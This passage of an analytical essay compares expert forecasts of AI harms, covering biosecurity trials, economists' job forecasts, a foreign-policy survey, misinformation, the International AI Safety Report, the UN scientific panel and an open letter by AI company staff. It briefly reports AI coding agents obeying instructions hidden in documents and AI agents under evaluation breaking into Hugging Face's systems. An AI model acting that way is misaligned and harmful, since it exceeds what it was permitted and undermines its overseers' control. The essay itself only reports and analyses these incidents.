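Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed. A small change was reasonable because the trial had so few successes in either group that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the novices' success rate, and it covered only the models of mid-2025. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median estimate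 rose to 0.7%.

Biosecurity specialists have therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. These errors suggest that the forecasts are weakest at judging what people can do with the information a model provides. Making a virus is also not enough to cause an epidemic, and nobody can run a trial of that further step.

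The biosecurity estimates also help interpret the Delphi panel's 21% estimate for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030. A yearly risk of 0.3% to 1.5% comes to between 1.5% and 7% over five years. That range uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the Delphi study's million, and includes epidemics in which AI played no part. Comparing a mean with medians exaggerates the gap, but the Delphi panel was probably thinking mostly of costly attacks rather than man-made epidemics.

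### Economics

Economists can draw on two centuries of experience with new technologies, and most expect AI to follow the usual pattern. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts for the United States between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sample was 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

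The median economist expects annual growth of 2.5%, somewhat above the figure of about 2% in most official forecasts. The economists also expect the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 58% in 2050. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, projects 62.2%.

The economists forecast modest change even though they expect AI to improve a great deal. On average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and even moderate progress would mean AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Many argued that businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

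The economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%. In that case, their median forecast for 2050 is economic growth of 3.5% a year, a labor force participation rate of 55%, and the richest tenth of households holding 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. AI would account for about half of the fall in participation, or 10 million jobs.

Whether this is a grave harm depends on whether one counts only the lost wages or also the economic growth. If each of the lost jobs paid $60,000 a year, the lost wages would total $600 billion a year, six times the financial threshold for catastrophe in the Delphi study. But the economy would also be $11 trillion larger in 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. That gain is many times the lost wages, so the country could compensate everyone who lost a job, and the harm would come from its failure to do so.

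The economists are much less sure about this scenario than about their main forecast. The ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer run from 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 and from 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. At 45.5%, more than half of American adults would be neither working nor looking for work. Published models differ even more. Karger and colleagues cite one by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. They also cite one by Daron Acemoglu in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

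Karger and colleagues also found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different expectations about the economic effects of equally capable AI, and relatively little from different expectations about AI's progress. For example, two economists might both expect AI to outdo people at office work by 2030, but better forecasts of AI capabilities would not settle their disagreement if one expects firms to dismiss their staff and the other expects firms to give them other work.

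The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls leading American economists, asked them about AI in May 2026. About 40 answered, and the centre gave more weight to more confident answers.

| Effect of AI in advanced countries over the next ten years | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A substantial increase in unemployment rates | 9% | Almost two thirds | 25% |
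| Lower earnings potential for substantial numbers of high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |

Panellists' comments in the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) suggest two reasons for the panel's doubt about unemployment. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that it was too early to know. Erik Hurst of Chicago and James Stock of Harvard noted that people who lose their work to machines often stop looking for a job, and official statistics then no longer count them as unemployed. This second reason fits Karger and colleagues' results, in which economists forecast an unemployment rate of only 6% even with rapid AI progress, while labour-force participation falls by more than seven points. A poll about unemployment can therefore miss much of the harm that economists expect. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would.

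Evidence so far on how AI affects jobs is mixed, and most of it concerns young people. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, so AI may not have been the cause.

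Evidence from later in 2026 is no clearer. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%, in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). These findings are all compatible with the economists' central forecast, but also with the start of a much larger change, since employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone.

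Economists and the public differ more over remedies. Among the economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

### World politics

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how AI would change the balance of power by 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) analyses 362 responses from April to June 2026. CFR had emailed its members and a network of foreign policy institutes in other countries. Among those who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. While 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, only 39% rated their knowledge of AI that highly.

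The experts largely agreed that international rules would be more fragmented than unified. On a scale from 0 (complete fragmentation) to 100 (common rules with enforcement), the median answer was 29, and more than 80% of answers were below 50.

The specialists split over how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. CFR offered a scale from two or three actors to dozens. 46% of the answers were on the side of concentration and 54% on the side of diffusion, with only 10% near the middle, so an average would reflect few of their views. CFR suggests that one camp expects better AI to keep requiring ever more computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap to build.

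Younger respondents forecast concentration more often than older ones, at 61% of those aged 35 to 49, 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. If the three groups had been the same size, the result would have been close to a tie, so the small majority for diffusion reflects the number of older respondents.

If only two or three companies or governments control the most advanced AI, one of them could more easily dominate the rest, but if dozens of groups can build it, more of them could use it for an attack. An expert's view of which outcome is more likely may therefore determine which serious harm they fear most and which policies they would support. Publishing a model's weights, for example, reduces the danger of domination but increases the danger of attack.

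Only 5% of respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to have kept pace with AI by 2035. CFR's headline finding, that governments are failing to keep pace, is a little too strong. Respondents were forecasting, not judging the present, and the other 95% includes anyone who chose "neither lagging nor keeping pace". Most of the experts are probably still pessimistic, given their answers about international rules.

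CFR also names the experts' top concerns as labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials who are supposed to oversee them. But the only specific concerns listed in the questionnaire were these three and courts' inability to deal with harms from AI, so anyone who worried mainly about war or engineered viruses had to write that in under "other". Respondents were also choosing where slow institutions would most likely cause instability, which is a narrower question than what they feared most from AI.

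More than 70% of the survey's respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governments' rules on AI more coherent, and only 9% thought that it would have little effect. CFR concludes that things will get worse before they get better. That goes beyond the answers, because the experts rated the effects of an accident if one happened within three years, not how likely one was. According to 53%, a conflict between the United States and China would instead break up the common rules that exist. But when asked who would bring about a binding treaty, respondents most often chose an agreement between those two countries.

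Brandt and Segal report that respondents thought military use of AI would make conflict between great powers more likely. They do not say how much more likely, and CFR did not ask for probabilities. Someone who expected the risk to rise from 1% to 1.1% would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to rise from 1% to 10%. Although the survey is good evidence about which way foreign policy experts think AI is pushing the world, it is weak evidence about how much damage they expect.

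Three quarters of the experts thought companies, armed groups and other non-state actors would gain leverage over governments, and almost 70% expected AI companies to gain the most. This expectation is similar to the fear of power centralisation that ranked near the top in the Delphi study.

### Misinformation

In AI Impacts' survey, 86% of the AI researchers were highly concerned about misinformation, but some misinformation specialists expect AI to make little difference. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who work on communication and political persuasion, argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown.

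Simon and colleagues disputed three common worries about AI and misinformation. They argued that AI can produce unlimited false stories, but the internet already held far more than anyone could read, and most people see little of it. Demand limits the spread of misinformation, and it comes largely from a small group of people who seek it out. AI can also make fakes more convincing, but people who want to deceive others already succeed with crude methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. On messages tailored to each reader, the researchers cited studies in which political targeting had only small effects on what people believed.

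The argument about demand is strong for political falsehoods, which spread mostly among people who already lean towards them, but it does not cover fraud. A parent who gets a call in a cloned copy of their child's voice was not looking for false information, and the criminal needs only a few victims. The argument is also weaker against the worry that people will stop believing true things, because a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake even if people have seen few deepfakes. Simon and colleagues also wrote before AI systems that hold long conversations had become part of daily life for so many people, and research on targeted advertisements may be a poor guide to their effects.

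The Delphi panel's estimate of 12.8% for a catastrophe from accidental false information falls between the two positions. The CFR survey adds little because it combined "surveillance or disinformation" in a single answer about democratic backsliding, so its results can't separate concern about one from concern about the other.

AI researchers and the sceptics may disagree less than the 86% suggests. AI Impacts asked how much concern the scenario deserved, while Simon and colleagues asked how much AI would add. Someone can be very concerned about misinformation and still think that AI adds little to a problem that social media and partisan politicians had already created. AI researchers also see every week how good the fakes have become, so they may judge the danger by that quality, whereas specialists in misinformation are more likely to judge it by how audiences behave.

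### Where the specialists and AI researchers agree and clash

Biosecurity experts and AI researchers largely agree that AI makes engineered epidemics more likely. The AI researchers' high concern about engineered viruses would be reasonable even at the biosecurity experts' low yearly risk estimates, because a 1.5% risk each year of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people is far higher than most governments would accept from a new industry.

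The AI researchers and the economists also agree on inequality. It worried 71% of the researchers, and the economists expect wealth to become far more concentrated if AI progress is rapid. Both AI researchers and foreign policy experts worry about democratic decline, and LEAP's panel thinks rapid progress would make it more likely.

Experts disagree most clearly about misinformation. They also disagree about jobs, but not as neatly along professional lines as public debate suggests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, while the economists' median forecast was 6% even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. That contrast is partly due to comparing one prominent person's view with a group's median. When Karger and colleagues put the same questions to economists and to people from AI companies and policy organisations,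 answers varied much more within each group than between the groups. The two groups gave almost the same chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, at 61% and 62%.

Specialists also disagree about whether slow institutions make AI more or less dangerous. Economists expect firms to adopt AI gradually, which would give workers time to adjust. Foreign policy experts fear that legislatures and courts will adapt even more slowly. Both firms and governments could be slow, and the harm would then depend on which is slower. If companies need twenty years to reorganise around AI and governments need ten to write the rules, most people may fare well. That outcome is less likely for military and criminal uses, because armies in an arms race and fraudsters have strong reasons to adopt a new tool as soon as it works.

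## Joint reports and open letters

Surveys and forecasting panels record each expert's answer separately, so readers can work out how much the experts disagree. People who write a text together are limited to wording they all accept.

Suppose five experts put the chance that AI helps to cause an epidemic with a million deaths by 2050 at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 40%. Only two of them would sign a statement that the chance is above 5%. All five would sign one that it is above 0.05%, though the most worried would think it absurdly weak. Drafters can avoid this problem by leaving out the number and writing that AI "could" contribute to such an epidemic, but all five would accept that wording even if their estimates were ten times lower. The group could also describe its disagreement with a sentence such as "our estimates run from 0.1% to 40%", which is more informative and which all five could sign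 without changing their minds.

Agreement also gets harder as groups and texts grow. If each of 40 experts has an independent 95% chance of accepting a given sentence, all 40 will accept it only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). A group that required unanimity would have to cut or soften most of its first draft. Long reports therefore tend to include a note that members support the text as a whole but not every line. Campaigners who want every signatory to agree with every word keep their letters short.

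### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report around the time of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the report. They showed early drafts to subject specialists, then sent a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. The panel consists of nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and from three international organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers, so they could comment on an assessment of their own products, but no reviewer had a veto. The writers incorporated comments "where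 appropriate", and Bengio was ultimately responsible for the text.

The report's senior advisers include Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' survey because of how it framed its questions. They also include Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add very little to productivity in the near term, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. A joint report can evidently attract people who would not agree on a forecast, or even on whether to make one. But their names do not show that they agree with the text, because under its disclaimer the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio.

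The UK government's notice on the project's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), tells the writers to seek consensus, meaning a text that the group jointly accepts. They should also explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree, and they may note dissenting views. In the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition says more mildly that contributors "differ on some points" but share a belief in constructive scientific discussion.

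Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. The harms with the best evidence are mostly the smaller ones. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, though there is little systematic data on how often. AI systems invent facts and write faulty code, and people have less chance to step in when agents act without supervision. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. There is less evidence on the harms that could become grave, and the executive summary gives no probability for any of them.

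| Harm | What the writers state as a finding | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | AI can find software flaws and write malicious code, and criminals and state-linked groups already use it | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices | How far material barriers still hold people back |
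| Jobs | AI has had no effect on total employment so far, but demand for early-career workers shows some signs of falling in certain exposed occupations | Whether new jobs will make up for the losses |

In each row, the finding describes what AI can do or has already done, and whether the harm becomes grave depends on the answer to the open question. The writers are confident about capabilities and early incidents, which they can document, but much less confident about what will follow.

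Job loss is also the only one of the eight risks in the executive summary on which the writers report disagreement among experts. Some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The writers call the outcome "uncertain" for cyberattacks and "difficult to assess" for biological weapons. Readers can't tell from this whether experts hold opposing views or hardly any have a firm view. Experts do disagree about other risks, since specialists in the Delphi study differed widely on misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

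Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Everybody can sign this statement because it rules out almost nothing. LEAP's median expert considers an AI catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, so readers have to settle a large part of the question for themselves. Bengio and colleagues do provide some help, with capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

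The choice of topics matters as much as the wording. For the second edition, the team narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy and environmental damage, partly to avoid repeating work at the United Nations. None of the eight risk sections is devoted to the concentration of power, although the Delphi panel gave it the third-highest probability of catastrophe. The omission reflects a decision about scope and is not evidence that the contributors thought concentration of power was unlikely.

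### The United Nations panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its founding document, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), tasks 40 members with assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, without prescribing policy, and limits them to non-military AI. This excludes a large part of the subject, since LEAP's panellists thought military systems were among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster.

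More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel through an open call in autumn 2025, according to the UN's FAQ. António Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that an American official complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members. Two of the 40 members are American, the most the rules allow for any country.

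The UN's selection criteria were expertise, range of disciplines, region and gender. None of these ensured a balance of opinions about risk. Only one applicant in 65 got a place, so the UN could have met all the criteria with many different panels, some far more worried about catastrophe than others.

Neither the resolution nor the FAQ contains a rule for settling disagreements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report of July 2026 as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The UN does not review or approve the findings. Members first met in March, and held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. At the UN launch briefing on 1 July, the other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, said the panel had written the report in about a month and a half.

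Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She argued that contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that what survived was the minimum on which all the members agreed. Her argument is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer that nobody has to endorse every point, and it assumes that negotiation removes only alarming claims. Members who fear catastrophe would object to reassuring claims as firmly as sceptics would object to alarming ones. Ressa herself said that such a group builds "toward the center", and the result seems closer to the middle of the members' opinions than to the floor.

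### What the UN panel found

Most of the harms the panel documents are serious but smaller than the grave harms defined at the start. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Several people have died after chatbots reinforced their delusions or suicidal thoughts, though courts have not yet settled many of the claims against the companies. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got popular AI coding agents to carry out harmful commands up to 84% of the time.

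The panel uses "may" and "could" when it describes grave harms. It writes that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". Members with very different estimates of how likely these harms are could accept both statements.

The panel's members handled disagreement unevenly. On jobs, they compared the American study of young workers by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen with Danish data that showed almost no effect, and concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is only one way to reconcile the two studies, which might simply conflict. Later, in a list of gaps in the evidence, the panel accepted that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

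The panel also sounds more certain about misinformation in one chapter than in its list of gaps. In the chapter, it states that AI-assisted disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem". In the list, it describes the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society as "poorly understood". A government official who read only the chapter would think the panel more certain than it is. The chapters on information also do not mention specialists such as Simon, Altay and Mercier, who think such fears are overblown.

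The panel writes that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise an attacker needs for a biological attack, while the real extent of the danger remains unclear. The claim that the extent is unclear is well supported, but the one about expertise is more doubtful, at least for laboratory work. In the trial that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict, novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet. That trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

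The line that drew most attention came from the press release, not the report. In it, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) presented this as the panel's own finding. The panel had written something similar, that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, but an agent can break an instruction without causing a catastrophe. "Cannot guarantee" is also a very weak claim, which someone who put the risk at one in a million could accept.

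The panel has since published a brief on loss of control. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that uncertainty about the future is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

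Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written in the Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the two expert groups defined loss of control differently, even though they had the same chair. In the Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In the UN brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An incident that people eventually halted could meet the UN definition but not the Safety Report's, which describes a much more severe event.

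### "Pacing the Frontier"

Signatories of an open letter can agree on a request without agreeing on the facts behind it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

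The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. The letter is therefore open both to people who want an immediate halt and to those who want the option only for an emergency and hope never to use it. It describes "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, but gives no probability, date or type of harm.

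Only 76 people, or about 6% of signatories, left a comment, so the reasons of the rest are unknown. The reasons given differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race in which survival depends on slowing down together. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentions the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of all, while Dawn Song of Meta points to AI agents that can exploit real software flaws. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. If a forecaster asked Gao and Song what would go wrong and how badly, they might give very different answers.

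The number of signatures is only a minimum for the number of supporters. If the companies had 20,000 employees between them, about 6% would have signed, and the share in favour could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Those who did not sign may have opposed the request, disliked a phrase, feared for their careers or never seen the letter. AI Impacts also had a low response rate, but it knew how many people it had invited and could compare some of those invited with those who answered. Its respondents could also choose "no concern", whereas employees cannot record disagreement on an open letter.

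Whether someone signs can also depend on who else has signed. An employee may find it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, once the head of the company has done so. A letter with a thousand names could therefore reflect far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

The letter is still useful, though limited, evidence. Critics of the AI industry have often asked for ways to slow it down, and the letter shows that some of the people who run its research want them too. These people know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, and many would lose money if progress slowed, which makes their request more credible. But international limits might protect the leading companies from competitors that are catching up.

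### Arguments for and against joint texts

A joint report gives every government the same record of evidence. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced AI models, and few of them could review hundreds of studies themselves. At the launch, Ressa said she hoped the report would bring governments back "to the same reality". The panel's task was to review existing research, and it did not repeat the experiments, so Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, overstated its work when he called the report's contents "independently verified" in a UN press release.

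Readers can also check the preliminary report's reasons, because it has 386 references. Anyone who doubts the 84% figure for attacks on coding agents, for example, can look up the study behind it. The Delphi panel's 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks is harder to check, because readers can see some of the experts' comments but not how each expert arrived at a number.

Joint reports go out of date quickly. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured an 80% success rate for one model on tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. The UN panel's short briefs partly address this problem because members can publish one within months of an incident, instead of waiting for the next annual report, due in May 2027.

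Vagueness is a common complaint, and the wording on catastrophe supports it. A group can be honest about uncertainty without being vague, even if, as one defence holds, a precise number would be false precision where there is no base rate. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, want the panel to use standard confidence terms for its claims, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is for each.

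Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate includes documenting them. They ask it to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a council aim for consensus on the final report, accept a two-thirds majority if necessary, and allow notes of dissent. A government that wanted to do nothing could quote a single dissenter and ignore everyone else. Publishing the numbers would reduce that danger, because readers can see from a statement such as "37 of 40 members agree" how rare dissent is.

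Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they complain that the report focuses on frontier AI and catastrophe at the expense of harms from existing systems. Of the report's eight main themes, only the one on AI agents deals mostly with highly autonomous systems and the loss of control over them. Others cover neglected languages, unequal access, disinformation and children's rights. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel does not explain how it chose its priorities.

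The choice of members also raises the question of whose interests they might serve. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the report contains no declarations for individual members. It names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and people who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not prove that anyone altered the report, and Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence of capture, but outsiders cannot check without published declarations.

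Bengio defends the ban on recommendations by arguing that evidence gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences. But the panel did not keep the two entirely separate. It calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required", a policy judgement that someone could reject while accepting all the evidence.

The two reports also don't count as two separate confirmations. Bengio led both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for its account of AI that diverges from human goals. Both groups warn that evidence about AI's risks may arrive too late for governments to act, but the UN panel's warning partly repeats the Safety Report's.

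## Who counts as an expert on AI harm

Bengio leads both expert groups because of his work on how machines learn, but their reports also cover epidemics, job losses and disinformation. Hardly any serious harm from AI has happened yet, so nobody has long experience of it. Researchers who want expert opinion on it must choose among people who know something related, such as how to train a model, how a virus spreads or how dictators stay in power.

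### Entry rules

AI Impacts accepted anyone who had recently published at a leading AI venue. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, required one peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate work in machine learning. A February 2026 survey covered only people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a closed meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

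| Study | Who could take part | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors of a paper in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues | 2,778 |
| Field | People with one accepted paper or a year of postgraduate work in machine learning | 111 |
| Saeri and colleagues | People with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions | 272, with 34 to 163 for each risk |
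| Murphy and colleagues | Prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers | 339 |
| Safety leaders' survey | People attending the closed meeting | 59 |

A doctoral student with one conference paper on compressing images could meet the first two rules but probably not the rest. An epidemiologist with thirty years of work on outbreaks but none on AI would probably not qualify for any of the five studies, even though engineered viruses are among the dangers that worry AI researchers most.

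LEAP has the most elaborate rule for choosing experts. Murphy and colleagues listed highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, contributors to major AI models and research staff at influential policy organisations. They added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 172 people recommended by other invitees. Recommended people who fitted none of the categories needed more than 1,000 academic citations, or 300 for students and junior researchers.

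LEAP has no strict quotas, but it gives its four professions equal weight in the results. Since the panel has 119 policy researchers and 68 economists, an economist's answer usually gets more weight than a policy researcher's. Equal weighting is a judgement about whose knowledge matters. A panel on engineered viruses might give a quarter of the weight to biologists, who have no group of their own in LEAP.

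In the Delphi study, relevant jobs included those at AI labs, safety organisations, think tanks and government AI agencies. Saeri and colleagues asked applicants screening questions about their careers and let them judge for themselves which risks they knew about. A cautious specialist may therefore have skipped a risk that a more confident generalist rated. Between 12.5% and 60% of the panel rated each risk, so none of the study's probabilities of catastrophe represents the opinion of all 272 experts.

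### Safety leaders and AI authors

The answer can depend heavily on which group is asked. The safety leaders' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was five times that of the published AI researchers who answered the most similar question from Grace and colleagues.

| | Safety leaders, February 2026 | AI authors, autumn 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
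| Cause | Any | Future AI advances |
| Period | Before 2100 | Next 100 years |
| Respondents | 59 | 655 |
| Median | 25% | 5% |
| Mean | 34% | 14% |

Part of the gap arises because the safety leaders' question did not mention AI, and at least one of them was thinking largely of nuclear war. In LEAP's median forecasts, AI accounts for about half of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the safety leaders also attributed half of the risk of extinction or disempowerment to AI, their median for AI alone would be about 12.5%, still two and a half times the AI authors' figure. They probably attribute much more than half of that risk to AI.

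The safety leaders' question also left out the word "severe", so disempowerment could include a future in which people willingly hand most decisions to AI systems that serve them well. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not be bad. The shorter period should have lowered the safety leaders' answers, but AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, which may have raised them.

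These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The median answer among the AI authors was 5%. No safety leader answered below that, and nine of the 59 answered 70% or more. Most people who attend a summit on existential security already think existential risk is high.

One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had partly chosen guests who shared their outlook, and had then recommended memos that argued for particular conclusions. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The dispute affects a result about harms bordering on existential risk. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. The critic thought the memos had promoted this idea.

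Field asked people in several professions the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain why their answers differed. Respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. But the sample had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

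Profession seems to matter much less for forecasts of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of LEAP's four professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to by chance. The professions are broad groups whose members need not share any opinion about danger. The people at the summit shared a concern, so a large gap between them and other experts is less surprising.

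### Inside and outside the AI companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a divide between researchers at leading AI companies and those at universities. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research and whether they could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one ever faster.

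Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The team found some of them by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", so the share among all AI researchers is probably lower. Seventeen worried that laws, institutions and human understanding would not keep up with AI, and six mentioned the concentration of power. Either problem could cause grave harm without threatening extinction.

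Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Everyone interviewed at the companies had considered such scenarios and regularly discussed them with colleagues. Some academics had hardly thought about them, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever did.

Participants offered several explanations. Company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Academics worked in a culture that rewards criticism, they remembered decades of broken promises, and some feared that colleagues would take them for cranks. Participants also said that "deep believers" in AI often leave universities for the companies. The more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

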